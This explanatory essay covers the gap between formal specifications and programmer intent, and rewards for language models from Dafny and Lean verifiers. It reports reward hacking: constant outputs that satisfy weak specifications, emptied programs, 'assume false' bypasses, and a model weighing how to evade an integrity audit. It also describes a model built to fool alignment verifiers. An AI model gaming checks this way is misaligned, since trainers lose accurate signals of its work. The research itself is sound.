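# The specification gap between formal correctness and programmer intent

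## What do specification, proof and code reward mean?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a program does what its specification requires. The specification is a statement of the required behaviour, written in a logical language that software can process. A successful proof covers every input that the specification permits. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, traces the idea to the 1960s and computer scientists such as Tony Hoare and Edsger Dijkstra. Proofs long required so much expert labour, often three to ten lines of proof for each line of code, that engineers reserved them for kernels, compilers, cryptography and other parts where faults have serious consequences. Language models now write programs and proofs together, and the tools that check the proofs can also supply the score used to train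 a model. The usefulness of that score depends both on whether software can judge a program against its specification and on whether the specification expresses what somebody wanted.

### From intent to program

Suppose a programmer wants a function that finds the largest number in an array, which is a numbered list of values. The intent is what the programmer wants the function to do, whether or not anyone has written it down. The request is the sentence the programmer types, perhaps "return the largest element". The specification is a formal, machine-readable statement of what the program must guarantee, and the program is the code that runs. The request may omit something the programmer took for granted, such as what to do with an empty array; the specification may misstate the request; and the program may violate the specification. A proof that the program meets its specification rules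 out only the last of these errors.

*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) describes this in terms of sets. Let R be the set of all pairs (x, y) in which x is a valid input according to the request and y is an acceptable output for it. A program p is right if (x, p(x)) is in R for every valid x. The formal specification defines another set, S, and a successful proof establishes that (x, p(x)) is in S for every input that S permits. The proof therefore shows that the program does what was requested when S equals R, and Agarwal and colleagues call such a specification faithful. They use the term autoformalization for having a model translate a request into a specification. R does not exist as a file, so software can compare a program with S but cannot check whether S equals R. The specification gap is the difference between the programs that meet the specification and the programs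 that do what their author wanted.

Most specifications consist of a precondition, which states what the program may assume about its inputs, and a postcondition, which states what it must guarantee about its results. According to the beginners' guide to Dafny, a programming language with built-in verification, the caller of a function must make sure that the precondition holds and may then rely on the postcondition. Logicians write the claim that program C meets a specification with precondition P and postcondition Q as a Hoare triple, {P} C {Q}. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines the triple as true if, for every input that satisfies P and on which C terminates, the output satisfies Q. A program that runs forever meets that definition trivially, so Dafny normally requires a proof of termination as well.

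### The largest element

Here is a first attempt at specifying the function, in Dafny's notation, for arrays of 32-bit integers:

```
method Largest(a: array<int32>) returns (m: int32)
  requires a.Length > 0
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < a.Length ==> m >= a[k]
```

The line with "requires" is the precondition: the array must not be empty. The line with "ensures" is the postcondition: the result m is at least as large as every element. It looks reasonable, and any correct program meets it. So does a program that never reads the array and always returns 2,147,483,647, the largest value that a 32-bit integer can take. No element can exceed that value, so the postcondition holds for every non-empty array and a correctly working verifier has to accept the program. (Dafny's ordinary integers have no upper limit. With those no constant would do, but a program could still return the largest element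 plus one.)

One more line repairs the specification:

```
  ensures m in a[..]
```

The result must now also occur in the array. Only one value can meet both conditions. If m and n both did, each would be at least as large as the other because both are elements of the array, so they would be equal.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SpecRL*, use almost the same function and show that the unrepaired postcondition allows 100 as the answer for [3, 1, 4, 1, 5]. They also point out that the weak postcondition causes problems for code that calls the function. Dafny reasons about a call using only the function's specification, not its body, so it cannot prove that the result is a member of the array, even when the function is correct. The same mistake also occurs outside teaching examples. Wang and colleagues show a model-written specification for a function that returns a shortest list from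 a collection. The specification fixes the length of the result but doesn't require the result to come from the collection, so [9] is an acceptable answer when the collection holds [1, 2] and [3].

### Verifiers and proof assistants

A verifier is software that tries to prove that a program meets a specification on every permitted input. Dafny is one, and Verus, for the language Rust, works in much the same way. The verifier breaks the claim that the program meets the specification into proof obligations, which are logical conditions that must all hold, and passes them to an automatic solver. According to its reference manual, Dafny uses Boogie, an intermediate language for verification, and Z3, a solver for logical formulas about things such as numbers and arrays. The programmer runs the verifier much like a type checker, and the compiler leaves the specification out of the finished program.

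Loops need help from the author. A verifier cannot know in advance how many times a loop will run, so it cannot simply trace each pass. The author instead supplies a loop invariant, a condition that is true when the loop starts and stays true after each pass. For an honest version of the largest-element function, which walks along the array and keeps the best value so far in m, a suitable invariant is that m equals one of the first i elements and is at least as large as all of them. Three obligations follow:

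- The invariant holds at the start, when m is the first element and i is 1.
- If it holds before a pass, it holds after the pass.
- When the loop stops, i equals the length of the array, and the invariant then implies the postcondition.

This is proof by induction, with the solver doing the routine steps.

A verifier's refusal is harder to read than its acceptance. Dafny's guide gives two main causes: the code and the specification really do disagree, or the tool is not clever enough to find the proof. Two standard terms cover the possibilities. A sound verifier accepts only programs that meet the specification, and a complete verifier accepts all programs that do. A tool that sometimes turns down a correct program for want of a proof is incomplete and may still be perfectly sound. (Rice's theorem, a result about the limits of computation, implies that no verifier which always finishes can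 be both for every program.)

In proof assistants such as Lean, by contrast, the claim that a program meets its specification becomes a theorem. A person or a model constructs the proof, mostly through tactics, which are commands that transform the goals still open. Bugs in the tactics matter little, because a small separate program, the kernel, checks every step of the finished proof. *What is the kernel?*, an online guide, explains that keeping the kernel small and isolated makes the whole system more trustworthy. Writing a proof in Lean takes more work than in Dafny, where the programmer writes hints and leaves the search to a solver. But *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) argues that Lean's explicit steps allow a model to diagnose a failed proof, while automatic solvers handle only limited kinds of proof and behave as black boxes.

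Both kinds of tool leave the specification gap open. Dafny's guide promises a proof that the code matches its annotations "(assuming they are correct, of course!)". Lean's reference manual distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means. It describes increasingly strict checks against bugs and deliberate cheating, but even the strictest depends on someone having stated the theorem correctly.

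### Scores from tests and scores from proofs

In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times, a reward function scores each attempt, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. A code reward is an automatically computed score for a program the model has written. Huang and colleagues, like Tan, train with a common method called Group Relative Policy Optimization. The model writes a group of answers to the same task, and each answer receives an advantage, equal to its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. For example, if two of eight programs earn 1 and the other six earn 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the successes have an advantage of about 1.7 and the failures about −0.6. Training then makes the two successful programs more likely and the six failures less likely.

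The formula has no term for intent. If one of the two successful programs searches for the largest element and the other always returns 2,147,483,647, training reinforces both equally. The constant program has no loop and needs no invariant, so a model that is still poor at proofs will probably produce it more often. Tan uses the term specification hacking for cases where a model earns its reward by satisfying a specification without doing the intended task.

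Code reward usually comes from tests, in which the training software runs the program on chosen inputs and compares its outputs with the expected ones. VERINA, a benchmark of 189 Lean tasks, has a median of five tests with correct outputs per task, and *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 1,006 Rust tasks, has a median of 268.5. Tests often cover only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, since there are about 18 quintillion arrays of just two 32-bit integers. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives this limit as the reason for taking the reward from a verifier instead, because a proof covers every permitted input.

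The move removes one kind of error but leaves another. A third program searches the array properly but starts m at 0 instead of at the first element. It is correct whenever the array contains a number that is zero or above, but on [−2, −7] it wrongly returns 0. The table shows whether each of the three programs passes a single test, which expects 5 for [3, 1, 4, 1, 5], and whether it can be proved to meet each of the two specifications.

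| Program | Single test | Proof, first specification | Proof, repaired specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct search | passes | succeeds | succeeds |
| Search starting from 0 | passes | succeeds | impossible |
| Always 2,147,483,647 | fails | succeeds | impossible |

Tests can miss violations of a good specification, as the middle row shows, though an extra test with only negative numbers would have caught the fault. Proof is not always better, because a program can be proved to meet a bad specification. Both wrong programs meet the first specification for all inputs, yet even the crudest test exposes one of them. The test's expected output records a small part of the intent that the first specification leaves out.

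A model can also cheat a proof-based reward more crudely, by editing the specification or telling the verifier to assume what it should prove. To catch this, Ma and colleagues run an integrity audit on each submission, which compares the specification in the submitted file with the original and searches for unproved assumptions. A submission that fails the audit scores below an honest but unfinished proof. The audit keeps the specification as its author wrote it, including any omissions, such as a missing requirement that the result occur in the array.

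### Too weak, too strong, and "sound"

A specification is too weak if it admits unwanted programs and too strong if it excludes wanted ones. The first version of the largest-element specification is too weak. If the repaired version used "greater than" instead of "at least", it would be too strong, because the result would have to exceed itself and no program could comply. When specifications are used to assign rewards, one that is too weak rewards wrong programs, and one that is too strong denies reward to correct ones. A single specification can have both faults, in different clauses.

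A stricter precondition, by contrast, makes the specification as a whole weaker, because the program has fewer inputs to get right. Wang and colleagues note that if no input satisfies the precondition, or if every output satisfies the postcondition, then every program meets the specification.

Many papers use "sound" and "complete" for specifications as well as verifiers, but they disagree on which term means what. Ye, Agarwal, Wang and their colleagues call a specification sound if it is not too weak and complete if it is not too strong. Xie and colleagues reverse the terms, so a sound specification is one that every correct program satisfies and a complete one admits no wrong program. *Beyond Postconditions* (2025) also uses "sound" in this second sense, for a specification whose violations point to real bugs, while *POSTCONDBENCH* (2026) replaces "sound" with "correct". Huang and colleagues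 measure both properties against the existing program rather than the programmer's intent, so a specification that exactly describes a faulty program would count as sound and complete.

Papers that define "sound" and "complete" the same way for whole specifications can still define them differently for preconditions. One VERINA task is to remove the element at position k from an array, counting from zero, and the right precondition is that k is less than the array's length. If a model writes "less than the length minus one" instead, it excludes a valid input, the last position. Ye and colleagues call that precondition unsound, but it is incomplete by Agarwal and colleagues' definition. Percentages of "sound" specifications from two papers therefore can't be compared without checking how each paper defines the term.

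## What does undecidability rule out?

When a verifier rejects a correct program, a better solver or hint may get it accepted. Rice's theorem (1953) implies that this work can never be finished. Several recent papers use the theorem to argue that automatic checks cannot give a perfect training reward or a general guarantee about AI systems. However, the theorem matters less for code rewards than it first appears.

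### The theorem and its proof

A yes-or-no question about programs is decidable if some algorithm finishes with the right answer for every program. Rice's theorem is about properties of programs that are extensional and non-trivial. A property is extensional if any two programs that compute the same function either both have it or both lack it. It is non-trivial if at least one program has it and at least one lacks it. Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato give the theorem in its usual modern form in *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*: an extensional property is decidable if and only if it is trivial.

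"Returns the largest element of every non-empty array" satisfies both conditions. "Contains a loop" is not extensional, because it depends on the program's code rather than its behavior, and a simple search of the code decides it. Limits on running time are not extensional either, so the theorem doesn't cover them, though some are undecidable for other reasons.

The proof shows that a decider for correctness would also decide halting, the question of whether a given program ever stops on a given input. Alan Turing had shown in the 1930s that no algorithm can do that. (If one could, a program could apply it to its own code, then run forever if the answer was "halts" and stop if the answer was "runs forever". Either answer would be wrong.)

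Suppose that an algorithm D decides whether a program meets the repaired largest-element specification, including the requirement to terminate. Take any program q and any input x, and write a new program t:

```
t(a):
    run q on x and discard the result
    return correct_search(a)
```

If q halts on x, then t goes on to the search and computes the same function as the correct program, so it meets the specification. If q runs forever on x, then t never returns anything and violates the specification. Applying D to the text of t would therefore determine whether q halts on x, without running t. D would solve the halting problem, so D cannot exist.

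This construction works because a program that never halts fails the specification. Under a plain Hoare triple, a program that runs forever meets every specification, so t would pass whether or not q halted. The proof then needs a wrong program in place of the correct search, such as one that always returns 2,147,483,647. The new t violates the specification if q halts and meets it if q runs forever, so D again determines whether q halts. Non-triviality guarantees that a suitable program exists, because at least one program must differ from the never-halting program in whether it has the property.

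### What remains possible for a verifier

Cousot and colleagues define a verifier as an algorithm that takes a program and an assertion about it, always finishes, and answers either "true" or "don't know". Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a verifier that always answers "don't know" never answers "true" for a false assertion. They call a verifier precise if it is both sound and complete.

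Their version of Rice's theorem applies to a sound verifier for a set of extensional assertions. The verifier must be able to prove at least one assertion about each program and, whenever it proves an assertion, every weaker one in the set. Such a verifier is precise if and only if the set is trivial, meaning that each assertion in it holds for all programs or for none. The impossibility for non-trivial sets follows from the original theorem. A precise verifier proves every true assertion in the set, so an answer of "don't know" would mean "false", and the verifier would be a decider. The original theorem rules out such a decider if even one assertion in the set is non-trivial.

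Cousot and colleagues also show that a sound verifier is precise exactly when it is the best sound verifier, so for non-trivial sets there is no best one. Suppose a sound verifier cannot prove that program Q meets its specification, although Q does. Adding a special case that answers "true" for Q and that specification keeps the verifier sound and lets it prove more. The same repair works for each further program that the verifier misses, but undecidability means that no finite number of repairs can make the verifier precise.

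### Arguments from undecidability

*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026), from the team that develops Alibaba's language models, argues that a perfect verifier is not a realistic target for training. Its main reasons are the vagueness of human intent and the pressure of optimization. A one-sentence footnote adds Rice's theorem as independent support, and the argument behind it is serious. Trainers don't know in advance which programs a model will write, so the reward has to cope with any program in the language. Every automatic judge of behaviour must therefore fail on some program, by accepting a wrong one, rejecting a correct one or never finishing. If it accepts some wrong programs, training will make the model more likely to write them.

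*No Certificate for Alignment* (Ayushi Agarwal, 2026) applies the theorem to the AI system itself instead of the programs it writes. Transformers, the neural networks behind language models, can perform any computation under certain idealized conditions. If an alignment objective depends only on a system's outputs (is extensional), and some systems satisfy it while others do not (it is non-trivial), then no algorithm can decide alignment for all such systems. A second theorem covers verifiers with limited running time, which can try only finitely many inputs. An aligned and a misaligned system may agree on all of them. Agarwal concludes that no procedure can be sound, complete and tractable (fast enough to use) at once, although any two of the three are possible.

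*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) describes how to construct, for any supposed verifier of alignment, a model that the verifier misjudges. The model runs a copy of the verifier on the model's own code, then misbehaves if the verdict is "aligned" and behaves well if the verdict is "misaligned". Melo and colleagues stress that this concerns arbitrary systems. Engineers could still build an aligned system from components with proven properties, combined in ways that preserve those properties.

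Agarwal's second theorem is the weakest of these arguments when applied to proofs, because it assumes that a verifier learns about a system only by trying inputs. In the paper's running example, a system outputs 1 for every input above a threshold θ and counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. No finite set of trials can separate a threshold of exactly 0.05 from every threshold slightly above it, but a verifier that reads θ can compare it with 0.05 directly. The paper's introduction mentions a proof that a sorting algorithm puts every list in order, which covers infinitely many lists without trying any of them. The theorem therefore limits only verifiers that test a system without reading its code.

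Agarwal also concedes that deployed language models fall outside Rice's theorem because they have fixed context windows and finite numerical precision. For them the obstacle is NP-hardness, which means no algorithm is fast in every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. This exception is less relevant to code rewards, because Dafny has unbounded integers and arrays of any length, so the theorem applies in full to the programs that a model writes in it.

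### One program at a time

Rice's theorem concerns a single procedure that must be right about all programs. For any one program, a correct procedure trivially exists, because either always answering "yes" or always answering "no" is right. The practical difficulty is finding out which and proving it, and the theorem doesn't show that this is hard for a given program. Rice made the same reservation in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* (1953): "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions."

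The program t is hard to judge because its author made an ordinary search depend on an unrelated question, whether q halts. A model can earn a reward without doing this. If it does, a sound verifier withholds the reward, and the model can submit the plain search next time. To reward a model for writing code, the verifier only has to accept at least one correct program per task that the model can find. Completeness in the sense of Rice's theorem is a far stronger requirement, since the verifier would have to accept every correct program.

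This also answers much of the argument behind the Qwen Team's footnote. Every judge makes errors, but its designer can choose which kind. A sound verifier with a time limit can err relative to the specification only by withholding reward from correct programs.

### Bounded inputs and bounded time

Real programs run on finite machines, and correctness becomes decidable with suitable limits. Limiting only the inputs is not enough. The program t runs q before it reads its own input, so deciding whether t is correct on even one array requires deciding whether q halts.

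Guaranteeing that every program halts does not by itself make correctness decidable. Suppose a program takes an array of length n and runs q on x for n steps. If q has not stopped by then, the program returns the largest element, and otherwise it returns 2,147,483,647. This program always halts, but it is correct for all arrays only if q never halts on x. Rice proved a related result, that the properties of the sets of values programs produce remain undecidable even if every program is certain to halt.

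A judge can decide whether a program is correct if there are both finitely many permitted inputs and a fixed number of steps for each. It can run the program on every input, stop it when its time is up and check the output. This assumes that software can check whether a given output meets the specification for a given input, as it can for the largest element. Finite memory has a similar effect. A machine with M bits of memory has at most 2^M states, so a program that runs for more than 2^M steps without outside input must have repeated a state and will never stop.

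Exhaustive checking would take too long, however. At a billion arrays per second, checking every array of two 32-bit integers would take about 585 years, and checking every array of three would take about 2.5 trillion years. An earlier preprint by Melo's group, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), concedes that finite memory makes these questions decidable in theory, but notes that even one megabit of memory allows 2^1,000,000 states.

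Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies to Melo and colleagues that finiteness changes the difficulty but doesn't remove it. Checking one fixed finite system is decidable but can be PSPACE-hard, and no fast general method is known for PSPACE-hard problems. Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem shows that checking a property across finite systems of every size is undecidable. The proof encodes a program's run as a logical formula that some finite structure satisfies exactly when the program halts.

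The reply is fair when a specification covers arrays of every length, since an exhaustive check up to length 10 establishes nothing about length 11. It has less force against a reward that judges one program under one stated set of limits. PSPACE-hardness also describes the worst cases, and searching an array is not one of them. A proof by loop invariant shows that the search is correct for arrays of every length without enumerating them. If the model supplies that proof with the program, the software only has to check it, which is decidable.

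### How much completeness does a reward need?

By Rice's theorem, the verifier that Ma and colleagues used to reward their model cannot prove every correct program if it is sound. This evidently did not prevent the model from learning, since its success rate at generating code for tasks held out from training rose from 66.1% to 93.5% on DafnyBench, a set of Dafny tasks.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, explain why a reward can leave out many correct programs. Let J be the share of correct programs that earn the reward minus the share of wrong programs that do. In their simplest model of Group Relative Policy Optimization, the proportion p of wrong programs changes at the rate

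dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²,

where η sets the speed of learning and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If J is positive, p shrinks towards zero, provided that the model sometimes writes a correct program to begin with. A sound verifier that proves only 30% of correct programs has a J of 0.3, judged by its specification, so the model still improves. The missed programs slow it down: late in training, p falls in proportion to 1/t instead of 1/t². Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by corrupting rewards for a three-billion-parameter model on Python tasks. Accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative.

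Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found similar tolerance in an eight-billion-parameter model trained on short Python problems. They inverted the test results for entire groups of answers, chosen at random. At every tested rate up to 20%, the average score late in training stayed within one percentage point of the score with clean rewards, although the confidence interval at 20% included a loss of 2.9 points. Performance fell substantially at 40%.

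Random errors harm training less than a real verifier's errors do, as Plesner and colleagues acknowledge. They drew new errors each time a problem came up, so a correct program that lost its reward once could earn it later. A verifier that cannot prove a certain kind of program will usually reject it every time, and training will steer the model away from that kind. This does little harm if the model also writes correct programs that the verifier can prove. If it writes none for some task, all its correct attempts score zero, and it learns nothing useful from that task until the verifier or the model's proofs improve.

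### The specification is an assumption

Rice's theorem concerns whether an algorithm can recognize the programs that have a fixed property, and its proof does not depend on whether anyone wanted that property. Melo and colleagues likewise assume a function that judges outputs correctly. They propose a filter that replaces any output the function rejects, and they say the main practical difficulty is defining the function. Yin (2026) observes in *Grading the Graders* that classical verification takes the specification as given and trusts it, usually because a person wrote it, whereas language models may now produce both the specification and the work to be checked.

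A specification that is too weak can do more damage than missed proofs because it can make J negative. Suppose a model writes correct search programs and only one wrong program, which always returns 2,147,483,647. Using the first largest-element specification, the verifier proves 30% of the correct programs and accepts the wrong one every time. Measured against what the programmer wanted, J is 0.3 − 1 = −0.7, and in the model of Rad and colleagues the constant program displaces the correct ones.

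## How does rewarding checked proofs avoid undecidability?

A trainer can avoid having to decide whether arbitrary programs are correct by requiring the model to prove that its program is correct. The model submits a program p with a proof π that p meets the specification S, and the reward is 1 if a proof checker accepts the pair and 0 otherwise. Rice's theorem rules out an algorithm that decides, for every p, whether p meets S, but the checker only has to decide whether π is a valid proof that p meets S, which an algorithm can always do.

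### Checking a proof and finding one

A formal proof is a finite list of statements. Each must be an axiom or follow from earlier statements by one of a fixed set of rules, such as the rule that A and "if A then B" give B. The checker checks each step in order and compares the last statement with the claim that p meets S. When every step is explicit, this always ends with a definite answer, so proof checking is decidable.

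Unlike checking a proof, searching for one may never end. A program could generate all possible proofs in order of length and check each one. This search will find a proof of p if one exists, but otherwise it will run forever without establishing that there is none. When proofs determine the reward, the model does the searching, and a failed search only results in a score of 0.

Rice's theorem covers only properties that depend solely on the function a program computes. It does not cover the checker, because two submissions can contain programs that compute the same function while only one includes a valid proof. Software can decide whether a submission includes a valid proof by reading its text, just as it can decide whether a program contains a loop.

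Lean follows this scheme closely, but Dafny leaves part of the proof search to its solver. That search might never end, so trainers set a time limit. Ma and colleagues allow 30 seconds for a Dafny program and 90 for a Python program checked by Nagini, and count a timeout as a failure.

### Proof-carrying code

This division of labour is older than language models. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, described how an operating system could safely run a program from an untrusted source. The system publishes a safety policy, and the supplier must attach a formal proof that the program obeys it.

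A year later Necula set out the general method in *Proof-Carrying Code*. The "code producer" writes the program and proves it safe, using any method and any amount of effort. The "code consumer" validates the proof with a short, simple algorithm, and can then run the program any number of times without further checks. Both compute the program's verification condition, a formula whose truth implies that the program is safe. The producer proves this formula, and the consumer computes it independently so that the producer cannot substitute an easier one.

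If someone tampers with the program or the proof, validation will usually fail, and if it still succeeds, the altered program is safe too. The consumer therefore doesn't need to know who wrote the program or why. Similarly, a trainer can rely on the check without trusting the model, even if the model would take any route to a high score.

Necula says the consumer still has to trust two things, the implementation of the proof checker and the safety policy. The policies in the paper were modest. In the main example, a hand-written assembly routine adds up the numbers in a list, and the proof shows that the routine reads only memory it is allowed to read and that, if it finishes, it returns an integer. A routine that always returned 0 would satisfy the same policy. That was acceptable because the consumer wanted protection from a malicious program and could use one policy for every routine of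 the same type. Rewarding code for checked proofs requires a separate specification for each task, which must define the correct answer as well as memory safety.

### Seventeen million lines

Finding a proof can take far more effort than checking it. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about where a particular function equals zero. Alpöge found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude and published it as about 17 million lines of Lean, which is probably more Lean code than people had ever written, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. According to the Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, Alpöge says that a printed version would be far too long for any human to check. Reading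 one line per second without a break would take 197 days.

Sutherland (2026) recorded in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one independent checker accepted the whole proof, a file of about 62 gigabytes, in 27 minutes 42 seconds on 80 parallel threads. Another took 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 threads. A third checked the 175,187 modules separately and stopped at its default step limit on five of them, where a step required a long computation. It accepted all five after Sutherland raised the limit. Such limits guarantee that a check ends, but they can also make a checker reject a valid proof.

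The checkers could not establish that the theorem in Alpöge's files was the Riemann hypothesis and not an easier statement with the same name. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, treats this question separately from the validity of the proof. The communities trust the formal statement in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, because people reviewed it. Loeffler and Stoll had reported on it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) before anyone had a proof, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. The statement is a single short definition, so they could read all of it. Two software tools then confirmed that the theorem Alpöge had proved was exactly Mathlib's, and Sutherland confirmed that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms, which ruled out an extra axiom that assumed the hypothesis.

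Precautions like these matter most when the person or model that submits a proof has a reason to cheat. On the Lean users' forum, Hernández recalled a proposal for a blockchain of verified Lean proofs, and said other users had immediately found all sorts of ways to cheat it (Hernández and Rute, 2025). Bugs in the checkers are also a concern, and Breitner (2026) recounts in *Riemann con leche* that people found several during 2026.

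### Correct programs that earn nothing

A proof-based reward excludes some correct programs. It rewards only programs that the model can prove correct, and some correct programs have no proof in a given system of axioms and rules.

The program described earlier, u, runs q on x for as many steps as the array has elements, and returns the largest element only if q is still running. It is correct for all arrays exactly when q never halts on x. If a proof system proved only true statements and contained a proof for every correct program, anyone could find out whether q halts on x by alternating between running q and searching all possible proofs for one that u is correct. The run would eventually stop if q halts, and the search would eventually find a proof if q never halts, because u would then be correct. This would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. So if a system proves only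 true statements, there are some q and x for which u is correct but the system contains no proof of it.

This is a form of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Adding axioms can supply the missing proof for a particular u, but the same argument then applies to the larger system.

Other programs have proofs that take people a long time to find. Mathematicians can restate the Riemann hypothesis so that a simple search would eventually find a counterexample if one exists. If q is that search, u is correct exactly when the hypothesis is true. Until November 2026, nobody could have proved that this short program returns the largest element of every array. A proof would now have to include Alpöge's 17 million lines, or a shorter proof of the same result, plus the steps connecting the hypothesis to the search.

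Training is more likely to lose ordinary correct programs that the solver cannot verify without more help. Ma and colleagues document a case in which a model received a correct Dafny method that reports whether a value occurs exactly once in an array, and had to supply the proof annotations. Its second attempt contained loop invariants that logically imply the postcondition, but Dafny rejected it because the solver had not inferred that the first i elements of an array are the whole array when i equals the array's length. On its fourth attempt, the model stated this fact explicitly and Dafny accepted the proof. Although the code was the same throughout, a pass-or-fail reward would have given each of the first three attempts 0.

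The same experiments give a rough estimate of how common this is. Ma and colleagues trained a second model, called a proof specialist, only to write annotations. Whenever the main model submitted a program on DafnyBench, the specialist replaced the annotations and left the code alone. In 165 of 1,589 evaluation episodes, about one in ten, the main model's submission failed and the specialist's version passed. In those episodes, the main model had written a program that met its specification but had failed to prove it. The true proportion could be higher, since the specialist also fails to find some proofs.

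### The writer chooses the program

These losses matter less here than they would to someone who had to judge programs written by others. A model doesn't need to write u when a plain search will do. If it submits a program whose correctness nobody can establish, the trainer can reject it, just as an employer could reject a program whose author can't explain why it halts.

The author can also change a program to make it easier to prove. Necula suggests inserting a run-time check before an array access, which makes it easy to prove that the program never reads outside the array but slows every run slightly. Training on proofs encourages the same tradeoff, because among correct programs it favours those with easy proofs, and a specification that covers only results does not reward speed.

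Checking looks harder when the author is malicious. An attacker can hide a flaw in one part of a large program, while a reviewer has to search all of it. A flaw is usually easy to confirm once someone points it out, but failing to find one is weak evidence that none exists. If the author must prove that the program meets its specification, the reviewer no longer has to search for violations, because any violation makes a valid proof impossible. Flaws that the specification permits remain as easy to hide as before.

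Being free to choose the program doesn't help if no program meets the specification. One DafnyBench task includes a method q that takes two natural numbers, x and y. Its precondition is that y exceeds x by more than 2, and its postcondition requires a whole number z whose square lies strictly between x and y. No such number exists for x = 4 and y = 8, because 5, 6 and 7 are not squares, so no model can complete the task honestly.

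### Partial credit for unfinished proofs

A pass-or-fail reward also gives a weak model little to learn from, because it learns nothing from a group of attempts that all score 0. Ma and colleagues designed their reward to distinguish among failures. They made 750 code-generation tasks from DafnyBench by removing the bodies of all methods, functions and lemmas from human-written programs. The model cannot change the specification and has to write both the code and the proof. It has up to 20 turns to run the verifier, execute its program or submit an answer, and only its best submission counts.

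Partial credit comes from the verifier's error messages, which show which proof obligations are still open. The reward sorts obligations into five categories. In code generation, postconditions have a weight of 1, preconditions and safety conditions (such as staying within the bounds of an array) have 0.5, and loop invariants and termination have 0.25. Let N_c be the number of obligations in category c that the task requires, e_c the number that the verifier reports as unproved, and w_c the weight. The obligation ratio Ω is a weighted average of the proportions proved:

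```
r_c = max(0, N_c − e_c) / N_c
Ω   = Σ w_c r_c / Σ w_c
```

Both sums run over the categories that the task requires. Suppose a task has two postconditions and two safety conditions, and an attempt proves all of them except one postcondition. The proportions proved are 0.5 and 1, so Ω = (1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1) / 1.5, or about 0.67. A program that does not compile gets 0.

The counts N_c come from the task with its implementation removed, before the model writes anything. Otherwise a model could improve its ratio by adding loop invariants that are just "true", which are trivial to prove. The weights are unequal for a similar reason. With equal weights, a program that compiled and had trivial invariants but no proof of its postcondition scored about as well as one with a proof of the postcondition in a simple case.

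### Making cheating unprofitable

The score of a submission adds a bonus and two penalties to the obligation ratio:

```
s = Ω + 2V − A − 3P
```

V is 1 if the program verifies and passes the integrity audit. A is 1 if the audit fails, for example because the specification has changed. P is 1 if the submission tells the verifier to accept something without proof. All three are otherwise 0. Ma and colleagues chose the numbers to produce a particular ranking:

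| Outcome | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete proof, specification intact | 2 to 3 |
| Honest but unfinished proof | 0 to 1 |
| Program verifies against an altered specification | −1 to 0 |
| No submission | −1.5 |
| Unproved assumption in place of a proof | −2 or less |

Silence needs a penalty because early attempts mostly score near zero. Without one, the model increasingly submitted nothing during the first twenty training steps.

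The audit compares the parsed content of each specification clause, so changing line breaks or reordering independent clauses makes no difference. A weaker postcondition, a stricter precondition or a missing clause counts as a failure. The audit also scans for assumptions, axioms and other ways around a proof, ignoring any that the task's author put there.

One episode shows why passing the verifier is not enough. A model that had to annotate a method for removing odd numbers submitted an essentially empty program. Dafny reported success because there was nothing left to prove. The program scored −0.6, which was its obligation ratio of 0.4 minus a penalty of 1 for the missing specification. The model's previous submission, a genuine attempt with an unfinished proof, had scored 0.6. On its next turn, the model restored the program, added one invariant and earned the full 3.

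In the other episode, which involved the impossible method q, the model worked out that no suitable z exists for 4 and 8, then wrote "assume false" in the method body. Anything follows from a false assumption, so Dafny reported that every obligation held. The submission had also dropped part of the original program, so both penalties applied, giving a score of 1 − 1 − 3 = −3. In its next turn, the model considered whether a differently phrased assumption would get past the check. Ma and colleagues give this as their reason for setting the penalty so far below the score for submitting nothing.

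The audit's comparison of specifications is stronger than its scan for bypasses, because the comparison has a known right answer. The scan relies on a list of forbidden constructs, and an omission from the list would let a false proof earn the full bonus. The ranking removes the incentive to cheat only when the audit detects the cheating. At the start of training, between 10% and 45% of submissions on DafnyBench failed the audit, depending on the size of the model. For the largest model, the rate later fell close to zero. Some of the early failures were probably not attempts to cheat. In the episode with odd numbers, the model's first attempt failed because it had rewritten a "for" loop as a "while" loop in code it was supposed to leave alone.

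### Results on DafnyBench

The largest model, with 35 billion parameters, went from verifying 82 of the 124 held-out code-generation tasks (66.1%) to verifying 116 (93.5%). A run with a pass-or-fail reward but the same environment, settings and amount of training reached only 88 tasks (71.0%). Supervised training on the benchmark's own solutions lowered the success rate to 53.2%.

The comparison with pass-or-fail is strong evidence that partial credit helped, because little else differed between the runs. Ma and colleagues report the best checkpoint of each run, chosen by its score on the held-out tasks, which somewhat inflates the scores of all the trained models. But that selection applied to both runs and is unlikely to explain a difference of 28 tasks. Partial credit made little difference when the model was given correct code and only had to add annotations (76.7% against 75.2%). Writing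 both the code and the proof leaves more ways to fail, so a reward that can rank failures is more useful there.

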